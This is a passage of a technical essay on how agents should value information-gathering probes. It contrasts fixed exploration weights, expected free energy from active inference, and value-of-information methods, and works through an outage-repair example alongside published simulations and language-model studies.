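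Tuning λ on past incidents in effect estimates the value of a bit, and that estimate holds only while the stakes stay the same. Suppose the same fault occurs in a minor service, where the right repair is worth 10, the wrong one is worth −10, and reading the log still reduces the payoff by 5. At 60% certainty, repairing the configuration immediately is worth 2 and reading the log first is worth 1, so the agent should no longer probe. But reading the log would still gain 0.268 bits and the repair would still have a 0.6 chance of success, so an agent with λ = 0.79 reads the log anyway.

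## Expected free energy: both terms as log-probabilities

A weight tuned for one set of stakes can be wrong for another, so it would help to score information and progress in the same unit. *Active inference*, a theory of perception and action associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, does this by describing an agent's goals as a probability distribution over observations. Log-probabilities can then measure both goal progress and information gain.

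### Preferences as probabilities

An active inference agent has one distribution for what it predicts it will observe and another, P*(o), that gives high probability to the observations it prefers. *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration* (Schwartenbeck, Passecker et al., 2019) simulates an agent whose log-preference is 4 for a large reward and 0 for the starting point of a maze, so the reward is e⁴ ≈ 55 times as probable under P*. The *surprise* of an observation here is −ln P*(o), so an observation the agent prefers has low surprise even if the agent did not predict it.

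The *expected free energy* of a step a is

G(a) = E[ln Q(s | a) − ln P*(o, s)],

where Q(s | a) is the agent's belief about the state after the step but before the new observation. The usual choice for the joint distribution P*(o, s) is P*(o) × Q(s | o, a). The agent then has preferences only about observations, and gets its beliefs about states from Bayes' rule. Substituting this gives

G(a) = E[−ln P*(o)] − E[ln Q(s | o, a) − ln Q(s | a)].

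The first term is the expected surprise under the agent's preferences, and the second is the expected information gain in nats. The agent takes the step with the lowest G. Switching from nats to bits could change the agent's choice under the weighted-sum rule, but it can't here because it multiplies both terms by the same factor.

If P* gives every observation the same probability, the first term is the same for every step, so the agent maximises only information gain, as Dutta and colleagues prove. If no step would teach the agent anything, the second term is zero and the agent maximises expected utility, with ln P*(o) as the utility. *Active inference, Bayesian optimal design, and expected utility* (Sajid, Da Costa and colleagues, 2021) therefore describes active inference as the sum of Bayesian decision theory and optimal experimental design.

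### The T-maze

The standard demonstration is a T-shaped maze. In the version Sajid and colleagues simulated, a mouse starts in the centre and can move twice. Cheese is equally likely to be in the left or the right arm, and the mouse can't leave an arm after entering it. A cue in the lower arm shows which side has the cheese. The correct arm gives a reward 98% of the time and the wrong arm 2% of the time. The log-preference is 6 for a reward, −6 for finding no reward in an arm, and 0 for anything else.

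Leaving out a constant that is the same for every step, the one-step scores for the first move are as follows (higher is better, so the total is −G):

| First move | Expected log-preference | Information gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the centre | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Visit the cue | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Enter either arm | 0 | 0.595 | 0.595 |

The mouse visits the cue. The arm that the cue indicates then has an expected log-preference of 0.98 × 6 − 0.02 × 6 = 5.76, so the mouse goes there next. In the first comparison, the cue scored only 0.098 nats more than entering an arm at random, because entering an arm also reveals where the cheese is, slightly less reliably. That comparison did not include the 5.76 that the cue makes possible. If missing the cheese had a log-preference of −5 instead of −6, entering an arm at random would score 1.095, and a one-step agent would skip the cue.

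Sajid and colleagues ran three agents for 50 trials each, occasionally moving the cheese to the other side. The agent that minimised expected free energy visited the cue every time and then went for the cheese. The agent that maximised information also visited the cue, but then stayed there or went back to the centre. The agent that maximised utility was as likely to wait in the centre as to visit the cue. After visiting the cue, it went to the left arm, where the cheese usually was.

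The utility agent did badly because it only scored ten fixed sequences of moves, including "wait, then go left" and "visit the cue, then go left". Both have an expected utility of 0, since a fixed sequence can't make the second move depend on what the cue shows. An agent that plans over beliefs would also consider "visit the cue, then enter the arm it indicates", which has an expected utility of 5.76, so it would visit the cue without any reward for information. The simulation shows that an information term helps an agent that ignores its own future learning, but not that maximising utility leads agents to ignore useful cues.

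The information term can still help substantially. Schwartenbeck and colleagues simulated a choice between a safe arm with a small reward and a risky arm whose chance of a large reward the agent had to learn. With the information term, the agent tried the risky arm for about ten trials, then settled on the better option. Without it, an agent that made few random choices never discovered that the risky arm paid out 75% of the time.

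### The weight moves into the preferences

Sharing a unit would remove the need for a weight if the agent's goals came as probabilities. In the outage they come as utilities. The usual conversion is

P*(o) ∝ exp(βU(o)),

where β is a positive number that the designer chooses. The expected surprise is then −β E[U] plus a constant, so minimising G is the same as maximising

E[U] + (1/β) × expected information gain.

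One nat of information is worth 1/β units of utility. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) derives the same formula and warns that information may distract the agent from its task unless the preferences are strong enough. If U measures progress, an exploration weight of λ on information in nats corresponds to β = (1 − λ)/λ, so AOI's weight of 0.35 would correspond to β ≈ 1.86.

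The utilities don't determine β. Multiplying every utility by ten doesn't change the choices of an agent that maximises expected utility. With expected free energy and a fixed β, the same change makes information count for a tenth as much relative to outcomes.

The outage also shows a problem that no value of β can solve. Suppose the agent sees whether its repair worked. That reveals the cause, and expected free energy counts this as information gain although the episode is over:

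| Step | Expected utility | Information gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the configuration | 40 | 0.673 |
| Repair the database | 10 | 0.673 |
| Read the log | −5 | 0.186 |
| Look up the last replica to write | 0 | 2.079 |

Repairing the configuration beats reading the log in both columns, so a one-step agent never reads the log. If β is below about 0.035, it looks up the replica and then repairs the configuration. Otherwise it repairs the configuration immediately. Either way its expected utility is 40, although 65 was possible.

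Defenders of active inference reply that preferences are not utilities on an arbitrary scale. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) treats preferred outcomes as prior beliefs in the agent's model, and describes the resulting behaviour as Bayes-optimal in the sense of both decision theory and experimental design. On this view, β is the precision of the agent's preferences rather than an extra setting. This is reasonable for a scientist modelling an animal, since the animal's behaviour provides evidence about β. An engineer building a repair agent has no comparable evidence and has to choose β, perhaps by replaying past incidents, as with λ. When the loss from a wrong decision is known, Dutta and colleagues also let their agents compare expected losses directly, so there is no need to convert them to probabilities.

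### Where the information term comes from

Many designers add a bonus for information simply because it works. Supporters of active inference make the stronger claim that curiosity follows from the *free energy principle*. According to this principle, living things act and perceive to minimise *variational free energy*, which measures how poorly an agent's beliefs fit its model and its observations. Supporters argue that an agent that always minimises free energy must, to be consistent, expect its future plans to minimise it too.

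Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, object that this argument doesn't determine how to measure the free energy of the future. Keeping the form of the present-day quantity gives

F(a) = E[ln Q(s | o, a) − ln P*(o, s)].

F contains the belief after the observation, whereas G contains the belief before it. They differ by the expected information gain, so G = F − EIG. Millidge and colleagues conclude that the information term is present "by construction" and doesn't follow from minimising free energy.

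They also argue that F discourages exploration, because it splits into a term for preferences and a penalty for changing beliefs. Whether it does depends on how one defines P*(o, s). With the definition used above, F reduces to the expected surprise, E[−ln P*(o)], which neither rewards nor penalises information gain. Their main point holds with either definition, because G is still F minus the information gain.

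In later work, Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, looked for a goal that does produce curiosity. They distinguish *evidence objectives*, which maximise E[ln P*(o)] and so amount to expected utility, from *divergence objectives*, which make the agent's predicted observations match the preferred distribution as closely as possible. The divergence equals

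E[−ln P*(o)] − H(o),

and the entropy H(o) is the information gain plus the noise. An agent that tries to match a distribution therefore seeks information without a separate bonus for it.

The divergence objective also rewards noise, however, so a noisy television could attract the agent again. Expected free energy avoids this because it equals the divergence plus the noise, which cancels the credit for unpredictability. Matching a distribution is also an odd goal for many agents. If P* gives success a probability of 90%, an agent that could always succeed would get a better score by failing a tenth of the time. Millidge and colleagues point out that people do something similar in experiments. When one option pays 90% of the time and another pays 10%, people often choose the second about a tenth of the time, although always choosing the first would earn more. A divergence objective may therefore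 describe some human behaviour well, but a team running an online service doesn't want a fixed share of its repairs to fail.

In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) keep variational free energy as the only objective and instead change the agent's model, adding *epistemic priors* that make informative plans more probable. Minimising variational free energy then means minimising the expected G plus a penalty for departing from the original model. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) extends the method to agents that also have to learn how their environment works. This work proves that one inference procedure can handle both perception and planning with expected free energy, but not that an agent has to be curious, because Nuijten and colleagues chose the priors to produce the information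 term.

### Planning further ahead with the score

Standard expected free energy scores fixed sequences of steps, as the utility agent did in the T-maze. *Sophisticated* active inference works out which step would be best after each possible observation, much as the Bellman equation does. This solves the problem with the log. The agent learns the cause whether or not it reads the log first, so the information terms cancel and reading it first scores better at any β. But the agent would still give up as much as 2.079/β units of utility for the useless replica lookup.

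*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) proves a more general result for agents that know how their actions change the world. As β grows without limit, the standard form maximises reward only when one step is left, whereas the sophisticated form maximises it over any finite horizon. In this limit, information has no weight of its own, and the agent probes only because it plans over beliefs.

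For smaller β, Wei interprets the information term as partial compensation for fixed-sequence planning, which undervalues probes because it ignores future observations. Wei proves a limit on how far an agent that plans this way can fall short of the optimal policy, and the limit is tighter with the information term than without it. But a tighter limit doesn't guarantee better performance. The proof also assumes that every step gains at least 2 nats of information, while learning everything about the cheese in the T-maze gains only 0.69.

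Nuijten and colleagues compared these forms of planning in simulations. In a T-maze, all three methods with an information term visited the cue and succeeded in every one of 200 episodes. Two methods without the term never visited the cue and succeeded about half the time, but neither planned for what the cue would reveal. A second maze had random movements and a safe exit worth 0.33, compared with 1 for the correct goal:

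| Method | Visits to the cue | Reached the correct goal | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard expected free energy | 66% | 61% | 0.56 |
| Sophisticated active inference | 100% | 94% | 0.96 |
| Epistemic priors | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

The standard form also has an information term, so the gap between it and the others comes from planning for later reactions. In a third task, the agent had to find a key and unlock a door but could see only nearby squares. It succeeded 89% of the time with or without the epistemic priors, and took an average of 30.7 steps with them and 27.3 without. The added reason to explore didn't help because looking for the key and door already brought them into view.

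### Guarantees that bring the weight back

Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity is Knowledge*, proved guarantees for both learning and regret. Their agent chooses the step with the highest

k × expected information gain − expected cost,

where k is a *curiosity coefficient*. The weight is thus explicit again, with k in the role of 1/β. Both guarantees require k to be large enough that, at every point, the information from at least one available step is worth its expected cost.

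By the first theorem, the average probability the agent gives to wrong hypotheses falls below ε within kH₀/(Aε) steps, where H₀ is the entropy of the initial belief. A is the smallest amount, across all steps, by which the cost predicted by the wrong hypotheses exceeds the cost predicted by the true one. The theorem is less useful for pure probes. Reading the log costs 5 whatever the cause, so A is zero and the theorem sets no limit on how long learning takes.

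The second theorem bounds total regret when the agent is searching for the best input to an unknown smooth function. The bound rises with k and with errors in the agent's estimate of its costs. In a simple test with k between 0.3 and 6, the smallest value gave the lowest regret. In another test, a k that was too small kept the agent from converging on the truth.

Li and colleagues also simulated an agent that used sensor readings to study a pollution plume. The agent needed a larger k for tasks where each reading revealed less, but raising k too far made its estimates worse. They recommend starting with a moderate value and increasing it only while the estimates improve, so designers still have to tune the weight for each task.

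## Value of information: pricing a probe in units of the goal

The *value of information* of a probe is the utility an agent can expect to gain by deciding with the probe's answer instead of without it. Because this value is already in units of utility, the agent doesn't need an exploration weight to convert information into outcomes. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out the idea in their 1961 textbook *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, and Ronald Howard developed it in *Information Value Theory* in 1966.

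### The one-step rule

Let V(b) be the expected utility of the best task action at belief b:

V(b) = maxₐ Σₛ b(s) U(s, a).

If probe q returns observation o, the belief changes to b_{q,o}. The value of information of q is

VoI(q) = Σₒ P(o | q, b) V(b_{q,o}) − V(b),

and its net value is VoI(q) minus the cost of the probe. Under the one-step rule, the agent calculates the net value of every available probe and takes the probe with the highest, as long as it is positive. Otherwise it takes the best task action. After each observation it updates its belief and repeats the calculation.

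In the outage, acting now is worth 40 and following the log is worth 70, so reading the log is worth 30, or 25 net. Looking up which replica wrote last is worth 0, because the agent would make the same repair after any of the eight answers. The optimal policy is therefore to read the log, skip the replica lookup and make the repair the log indicates.

The rule also adjusts to the stakes. In the minor service, the log is worth only 4 and reading it takes 5, so the agent makes the repair immediately, whereas a fixed weight led it to read the log.

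A probe that always revealed the cause of the outage would raise the expected utility from 40 to 100. This gain of 60 is the *value of perfect information*, the most that any probe could add here. The agent can therefore reject a probe without further analysis if running it would lower utility by more than 60.

The value of a probe depends partly on the agent's alternatives. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) give an example with three options in *Selecting Computations*. Option X is worth −1.5 or 1.5 and option Y is worth 0.25 or 1.75, each with equal probability, while option Z has a known value. Inspecting X or Y subtracts 0.2 from the agent's payoff; the probe values below are before this subtraction. If Z is worth 0, an agent that inspects nothing would choose Y, which is worth 1 on average. Inspecting Y is then worth nothing, because the agent would still take it at 0.25, but inspecting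 X is worth 0.25. If Z is worth 1 instead, Y becomes the better option to inspect. Inspecting X is still worth 0.25, but inspecting Y is now worth 0.375, because the agent can switch to Z if Y turns out to be worth 0.25.

### Why free information can't hurt an ideal agent

The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof in 1967 that free information never has a negative expected value for an agent that maximises expected utility. Let a* be the best action at the current belief. By the rules of probability, its expected utility now is the average of its expected utilities after each possible observation:

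V(b) = EU(a* | b) = Σₒ P(o) EU(a* | bₒ).

After each observation, the best action is at least as good as a*, so EU(a* | bₒ) ≤ V(bₒ). Therefore

V(b) ≤ Σₒ P(o) V(bₒ),

and the value of information is at least zero. The agent could always ignore the answer and do a* anyway. The value is positive if some possible observation would make another action strictly better.

The gain from reading the log comes from the readings that indicate B. If the agent repairs the configuration regardless of the reading, those that indicate A contribute 44 to the expected utility and those that indicate B contribute −4, for the same total of 40 as before. If the agent instead switches to the database when the reading indicates B, the −4 rises to 26.

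Others found versions of the result before Good. Frank Ramsey wrote one in an unpublished note in the 1920s, which Skyrms describes in *The Value of Knowledge*. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, identifies Hosiasson's work from 1931 as a neglected forerunner.

The proof assumes that the probe is free and does not change the state or the available actions. Skyrms illustrates a probe that does change the state with a comedy film in which a man has to keep a match dry. He is sure that it is dry because he lit it a little while ago to check. The proof also assumes that the agent expects to update its belief by Bayes' rule and then choose the best action. Skyrms's "compulsive loser" updates correctly but then picks the worst action, so information harms him.

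All of these expectations use the agent's own model, so the theorem doesn't protect an agent that trusts a log too much, like the earlier agent whose log was right only 60% of the time.

Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, argues that the theorem can fail even when the usual assumptions hold. In one of his cases, a reader can look up the villain of a crime novel before choosing between the novel and a biography. Knowing the answer would make the novel less enjoyable, whoever the villain is. The reader would be right to refuse the free information, because learning it changes the value of an option.

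In another case, the decision to check is itself evidence about the payoffs. An agent can check whether it is raining before choosing between a black box and a white box. The rain has no bearing on what the boxes contain. A reliable predictor has put $1 in the black box if she expected the agent to check, or $2 in the white box if she didn't, and left the other box empty. The agent starts out thinking that the two predictions are equally likely. If it doesn't check, it takes the white box, for an expected $1. If it checks, it becomes confident that she predicted this and takes the black box, which its original beliefs valued at only $0.50.

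Whether an agent accepts free information also depends on its decision theory. Under *evidential* decision theory, an agent judges an action partly by what the action indicates about the world, including things the action doesn't affect. Skyrms shows that such an agent may refuse a free look into a box because choosing to look would be evidence that the contents are bad. None of these problems arises in the outage, because reading the log doesn't change the cause, and the only evidence it provides about the cause is the log's contents.

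### When value equals information gain

Suppose the agent's final task is to make a forecast instead of a repair. It announces a probability r(s) for each state and then loses −log₂ r(s) points, where s is the true state. This penalty is called *log loss*. The expected loss,

−Σₛ b(s) log₂ r(s),

is smallest when the agent announces its actual belief, r = b, and it then equals the entropy H(b). The value of a probe is therefore

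H(b) − Σₒ P(o) H(bₒ),

which is exactly the expected information gain. Dutta and colleagues prove this as a special case of a general condition: a probe is worth taking when it reduces the smallest achievable expected loss by more than its cost.

For an agent that has to forecast both the cause of the outage and the last replica to write, the log is worth 0.268 points and the replica lookup is worth 3. Pure information gain is thus the right score for an agent whose job is to forecast every hidden fact in its model. The repair agent has a different job, and for that job the worth of a bit isn't constant:

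| Initial probability of a bad configuration | Information gain from the log (bits) | Value of the log | Value per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.278 | 45 | 162 |
| 0.6 | 0.268 | 30 | 112 |
| 0.7 | 0.236 | 15 | 64 |
| 0.8 | 0.182 | 0 | 0 |

From the first row to the last, the information gain falls by about a third and the value falls to zero. No fixed value per bit fits all four rows, even though every bit is about the cause.

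### Probes that are better for every decision

Sometimes an agent can rank two probes without knowing how much each outcome is worth. David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that probe X is at least as valuable as probe Y for every decision exactly when the agent could imitate Y by adding random noise to the results of X. For example, randomly reversing one in six readings from a log that is right 80% of the time produces a log that is right 70% of the time. The more accurate log is therefore at least as valuable, whatever the agent believes and whatever the repairs are worth.

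Most pairs of probes have no such ranking. Suppose the configuration has a self-test that reports an error half the time when the configuration is bad, and never when it is sound. Adding noise can't remove the log's false alarms, and the self-test misses too many bad configurations to imitate the log. Which one is more valuable depends on the payoffs:

| Probe | Information gain (bits) | Value at the usual payoffs | Value if wrongly repairing the configuration is worth −500 |
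|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.268 | 30 | 24 |
| Self-test | 0.281 | 15 | 45 |

The self-test gives the agent slightly more information than the log in both cases. At the usual payoffs, it is worth half as much as the log, because the agent remains quite unsure when the test reports no error. It is worth more when a mistaken configuration repair would be a disaster, because an error report makes that repair completely safe.

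### Deciding whether to keep thinking

An agent can also learn by thinking. A game program that examines another line of play receives no new observation, but its estimates of the moves' values change. Skyrms shows that Good's theorem covers this case if the agent trusts its future beliefs, meaning that if it learned now what it would believe after thinking, it would adopt those beliefs.

According to Hay and colleagues, James Matheson and Good independently proposed choosing computations by their value in 1968. The approach later became known as *rational metareasoning*. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, applied it to the board game Othello. Let α be the estimated value of the best move so far, and let p(x) be the probability density of another move's estimated value after more search. The expected benefit of that search is

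∫ p(x)(x − α) dx, taken over all x above α.

Results below α add nothing to the value of a search because the program would keep its current move. If the best move has a value of 10 and more search would change another move's estimate from 8 to either 14 or 2 with equal probability, the search is worth ½ × (14 − 10) = 2. If the estimate could change only to 9 or 7, the search is worth nothing.

The program repeatedly runs the computation with the highest net value and plays its current best move once no computation has a positive net value. It evaluates each computation as if it were the last, an assumption that Russell and Wefald found untenable in general. Even so, the program beat a standard *alpha-beta* search, which explores to a fixed depth and skips branches that can't affect the result.

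*Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013; first published in 1990) refined the method by letting the program examine one reply at a time. Against an alpha-beta search six moves deep, the new program won six games and lost two. It examined about 76,000 positions, while its opponent examined 4.6 million. Against a search two moves deep, each program won eight games, and the new one examined about a fifth as many positions. Both sides used the same evaluation function. The tournaments were small, and Russell adjusted how heavily the program weighed time for each opponent so that it would play at least as well. Counting positions also leaves out the time the program spends deciding which ones to examine.

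Hay and colleagues prove that an optimal agent performs, on average, at most as many computations as the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. The same bound applies to probes. If the outage agent could read any number of independent logs at a cost of 5 each, and perfect information is worth 60, an optimal policy would read at most 60/5 = 12 logs on average.

Hay and colleagues also explain why bandit rules are poorly suited to this problem, although game programs often use them. Trying a bad option in a bandit problem loses real reward, but simulating a bad move takes only computing time. A program that follows bandit rules therefore simulates unpromising moves too rarely, and the rules include no criterion for when to stop simulating and play. Rules based on the value of information did better than bandit rules in tests on choosing among uncertain options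 and on Go.

Overthinking by language models raises the same question. *MetaCtrl* (2026) attributes it to a failure of metareasoning, since further reasoning is worthwhile only when its expected benefit exceeds its cost. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) found that additional reasoning helped less as budgets grew, and that stopping at a moderate budget could save much computation with similar accuracy. They also linked longer reasoning to models abandoning correct answers. Good's theorem allows for the occasional loss of a correct answer, but if more reasoning lowers a model's overall accuracy, even ignoring the cost of that reasoning, the model isn't updating its beliefs as the theorem assumes.

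*Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) tested an agent that explicitly chooses its next computation. Across three frontier models and four benchmarks, it outperformed direct control in every matched comparison at the main budget settings. This is evidence for making the choice explicit, but not for any particular formula for the value of a computation.

### Choosing what to measure

The *knowledge-gradient policy* applies the one-step rule to noisy measurements. An agent has to pick one of several options and can first measure some of them, perhaps more than once. If μᵢ is the current estimate for option i, the value of measuring option x is

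KG(x) = E[maxᵢ μᵢ after measuring x] − maxᵢ μᵢ.

The agent measures the option with the highest knowledge gradient (KG), updates its estimates and repeats. When it has used up its measurements, it takes the option with the highest estimated value.

If the estimates are independent and normally distributed, the calculation is short. Let d be the gap between option x's estimate and the best of the other estimates, and let σ̃ be the standard deviation of the change that the measurement will make to x's estimate. Then

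KG(x) = σ̃ [φ(z) + zΦ(z)], with z = −d/σ̃,

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve. Suppose an engineer wants the fastest of three server settings:

| Setting | Estimated requests per second | d | σ̃ | KG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 2 | 1 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 48 | 2 | 2 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 0.83 |

The engineer should measure setting 3. It looks the slowest, but its estimate is so uncertain that it could be the fastest by a wide margin. Measuring setting 1 is worth almost nothing because the result is unlikely to change the choice.

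Peter Frazier, Warren Powell and Savas Dayanik extended the policy in 2009 to correlated beliefs, where measuring one option also changes the estimates for similar options. According to the paper's test-of-time award citation, reproduced on Powell's website *The Knowledge Gradient*, the method has uses well beyond picking the best option, including bandit problems.

### Asking the user or committing to an answer

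Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, tested the one-step rule on language-model agents that could either ask the user a question or commit to an answer. At each turn, the agent works as follows:

1. The language model gives a probability for each thing the user might want, or for each possible diagnosis.
2. The agent considers a few questions with a fixed set of replies, such as yes and no.
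3. For each question, the model predicts how likely each reply is and what the agent would believe after hearing it.
4. The agent calculates the expected utility of its best answer after each reply, averages over the replies, and subtracts the utility of answering now and the price of the question.
5. It asks the question with the highest net value, or commits if no question has a positive one.

Dong and colleagues ran the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks. Two were guessing games with different stakes. In one, the agent identified one of 100 animals for a reward of 1, and in the other it diagnosed one of 15 diseases for a reward of 10. In the flight task, the agent saw five of a user's earlier choices and predicted which of three new flights the user would prefer. In the shopping task, the researchers removed details from requests, so that "buy a red Adidas t-shirt,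 size medium" might become "buy a t-shirt".

The alternatives were to ask nothing, to ask a fixed number of questions, to let the model decide when it was ready, or to ask until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. With GPT-4.1, the combined results for animals and diagnoses were:

| Method | Utility at 0.01 per question | Utility at 0.05 per question |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0.70 | 0.70 |
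| Model decides when it is ready | 10.26 | 2.89 |
| Best confidence threshold | 11.49 | 7.84 |
| Best fixed number of questions | 14.40 | 8.30 |
| Value of information | 14.14 | 9.07 |

Each figure adds up the results of ten animal games and one diagnosis, so the maximum is 20 before subtracting the penalty for questions. At the lower penalty, the one-step rule clearly beat the best threshold but did slightly worse than asking 20 questions about every animal and 10 about every illness. At the higher penalty, it beat both. In the flight task at the lower penalty, it averaged 1.5 questions and earned the same reward as a fixed policy that asked four.

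Dong and colleagues report that the rule matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Its main advantage was needing no new threshold for each task and price. Two examples show how it responded to the stakes. In an animal game worth 1, the one-step rule stopped after eight questions at 55% confidence and guessed correctly, while the threshold method continued to question 17. In a diagnosis worth 10, the threshold method stopped after nine questions with the wrong disease, while the one-step rule continued to question 13 and found the right one.

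The rule did less well when the penalty for each question was high. In a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash at five penalty levels, its lead over the best alternative was largest at 0.05, where it scored 5.01 against 3.65. At 0.10 it scored 1.38 against 2.28, and at 0.20 it scored −0.96, below the 0 for never asking. An agent with accurate beliefs asks only when it expects a net gain, so it shouldn't do worse on average than one that never asks. Unless this result was chance, the agent probably overestimated how much its questions would help. Dong and colleagues found that the models' stated probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diagnoses.

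Dong and colleagues describe the method as free of parameters, but someone still has to supply a utility function and a penalty for each question. In these experiments the researchers set both, and the tenth question to a user carried the same penalty as the first, though a real user may find the tenth much more annoying. But unlike λ, these numbers have a meaning outside the algorithm, so a designer can estimate them by asking users or looking at past losses.

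A rough estimate is often enough. Suppose the designers of the outage agent don't know how much damage a wrong repair does, and give a wrong repair the value −L. Repairing the configuration immediately is then worth 60 − 0.4L and following the log is worth 80 − 0.2L, so the log is worth 20 + 0.2L. Even if a wrong repair does no damage, that is more than the 5 deducted for reading it. The minor service would need more careful estimates, because the log's value there is close to the deduction.

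## Why one-step value of information stops too early

The one-step rule values each probe as if the agent had to act immediately afterwards. This can make a useful series of probes look worthless. Suppose that, in the outage example with its usual payoffs, the agent is already 90% sure that the configuration is bad. Each probe now identifies the true cause with a probability of only 0.7, and the agent can run several probes whose errors are independent.

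Repairing the configuration immediately is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 85. Repairing the database becomes the better choice only if the probability of a bad configuration falls below 0.5, which takes three contrary results in a row:

| Results naming the database, in a row | Probability of a bad configuration | Better repair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | Configuration |
| 1 | 0.794 | Configuration |
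| 2 | 0.623 | Configuration |
| 3 | 0.415 | Database |

The first probe can't change the repair, so its value of information is 0. Now consider a plan to keep probing until a result names the configuration, with a limit of three probes. The agent switches to the database only after three contrary results. This happens with probability 0.1 × 0.7³ = 0.0343 when the database really has failed, and 0.9 × 0.3³ = 0.0243 when it hasn't. Switching gains 150 in the first case and loses 150 in the second, so the plan is worth

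150 × (0.0343 − 0.0243) = 1.5.

The agent always runs the first probe, runs the second with probability 0.34 and the third with probability 0.13, for an average of 1.47 probes. The plan is therefore worthwhile whenever a probe costs less than about 1.02. An agent following the one-step rule never starts probing unless the probe is free. Yet if it somehow already had two contrary results, the next probe's value under the same rule would be 11.5.

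In *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (2013; first published in 1991), Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton point out that the one-step procedure contradicts its own assumption that the agent will act after at most one more test, because it repeats the calculation after each test and may recommend another.

### Three reasons the first step looks worthless

In the example above, evidence has to accumulate before it can change the decision. Each probe still gives the agent about 0.044 bits of information about the cause. An agent rewarded for information gain might therefore start probing here, but it would have no good reason to stop at the right time.

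*Complementary probes* are harder to detect. In the earlier example, each of two servers is equally likely to run the old or the new software version. Suppose the configuration is at fault if the versions differ, and the database if they match (the XOR of two bits). Acting is worth 25 after zero or one check and 100 after both, so each check alone is worth 0 but the pair is worth 75. A bonus for information about the cause wouldn't help, because the first check alone reveals nothing about it. Agents that question users have the same difficulty when one answer matters only once they know others.

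A step may also prepare for a probe without revealing anything itself. A robot in a dark room may have to walk to the light switch, away from both doors, before it can see which one is open. In the original outage, with a 60% chance of a bad configuration, suppose logging is off and turning it on reduces the payoff by 2. Reading the log still reduces it by 5. Turning on logging and following the log is worth 70 − 2 − 5 = 63, compared with 40 for an immediate repair, but turning on logging scores −2 under the one-step rule. Even an agent that counted information about every hidden fact would see no gain in this step.

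### Why a little information is often worth nothing

Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved in 1984 that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has zero marginal value. Let θ measure how informative a probe is, with θ = 0 for a probe that reveals nothing, and let V(θ) be the expected utility of acting on its result. Under those conditions, V′(0) = 0. If information is ever useful, its value must therefore grow at an increasing rate over some range.

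The reason is clearest when everything varies smoothly. At θ = 0 the agent takes the same action a₀ whatever it observes. A slight increase in θ changes the probabilities of the observations, and its first effect on expected utility is

V′(0) = Σₛ P(s) U(s, a₀) Σₒ ∂P(o | s, θ)/∂θ, evaluated at θ = 0.

The observation probabilities always sum to 1, so their changes sum to 0 and the whole expression is 0. Changing the action also has no effect at first, because a₀ was already the best action.

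Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, extend the theorem to more general problems and show what happens when its conditions fail. One condition is that slightly informative evidence doesn't abruptly change the best action, which fails when the agent is indifferent between actions. With the outage payoffs and a 50% belief, one probe of accuracy r is worth 150(r − 0.5), so even a slightly informative probe has value. At a 90% belief, a single probe is worth nothing until r exceeds 0.9.

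The other condition is that slightly more information should move beliefs only slightly, which fails for a probe that usually finds nothing but is occasionally conclusive. Suppose a check detects a failed database only 10% of the time but never gives a false alarm. At the 90% belief, this check is worth 0.1 × 0.1 × 150 = 1.5 by itself, as much as the whole three-probe plan, yet it gains only 0.034 bits, less than one of the 70% accurate probes. The one-step rule handles such a check well because a single result can change which repair the agent chooses.

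Chade and Schlee prove that changing the units of information doesn't remove the problem of the zero at the start if the price is converted too. If the first small amount costs more than it is worth but a larger amount is worth its price, that holds in any unit. How a probe becomes more informative does matter. In some models with normally distributed measurements, value rises from the first observation and each further observation adds less. But Chade and Schlee also construct a problem with such measurements in which every additional observation adds more than the one before.

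Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, shows how much the returns to information depend on the way it is measured. He measures the amount of information by the average distance that beliefs move, such as the fall in entropy, and assumes that the agent gets the most useful probe of any given amount. The value of information then has no increasing returns, and even the first small amount is worth something. His proof considers an agent that runs one probe with probability v and another the rest of the time. Both the amount of information and its value are then weighted averages across the two probes, so the best probe of that average amount is worth at least the average value.

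In the 90% example, a perfect test of the cause gains 0.469 bits and is worth 15. A one-in-ten chance of running it gains 0.047 bits on average and is worth 1.5, whereas a 70% accurate probe gains almost as many bits and is worth 0. An agent that can design its own probes but can gain only a little information should therefore choose a small chance of conclusive evidence. If the agent instead gets the least useful probe for each amount of information, Whitmeyer finds that small amounts are worth nothing at almost every initial belief. An agent with a fixed list of logs can't design its own probes, so the favourable result offers it little protection.

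The value of a weak probe also depends on what other evidence the agent expects to receive. *Free Information Acquisition* (2023) finds that expecting free information later can lead an agent to acquire more now. If two free 70% accurate results will arrive before the outage agent has to act, those results alone would not change its decision, but one additional probe would be worth 1.5 to it.

### Greedy guarantees no longer apply

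The 63% guarantee for greedy selection requires diminishing returns. Krause and Guestrin prove that the value of information lacks this property, even when one hidden cause produces otherwise independent observations.

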